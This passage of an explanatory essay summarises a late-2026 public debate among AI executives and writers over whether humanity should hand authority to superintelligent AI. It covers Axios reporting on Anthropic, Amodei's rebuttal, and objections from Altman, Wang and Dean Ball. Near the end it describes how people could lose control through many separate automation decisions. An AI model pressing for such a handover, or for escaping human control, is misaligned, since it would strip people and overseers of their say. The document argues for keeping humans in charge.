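In November 2026, AI executives and writers argued publicly about handing over control to AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Teslo objects that people would live in comfort but no longer choose their civilisation's direction, and that most of humanity would not have consented. Teslo also quotes Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and takes the opposite view. Alexander would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. His argument depends on the AI caring about people, while Barnett's allows for AI systems with quite different goals.

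*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people will want to turn safety-critical decisions over to AI, but should in many cases stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

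Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but has mixed views on automating particular tasks. In many cases, he thinks it is clearly desirable for AI to drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish. He might slow or stop some uses to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI on its own.

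Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has criticized what he calls the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. He says people in the industry share this belief because it seems inevitable, not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball thinks they have overestimated how quickly AI will displace people, but concedes that he could be wrong. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he notes that his views are not necessarily OpenAI's.

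None of these executives publicly defended letting AI govern, but Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks may not hold in practice. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose control through thousands of separate decisions to automate a task, each sensible on its own, without anyone choosing to hand society over to AI.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits could make people poorer if more capable AI would have produced more wealth and people were sure to receive some of it. Someone who cared only about income would then oppose the limits, while someone who valued self-government might think them worth the lost income.
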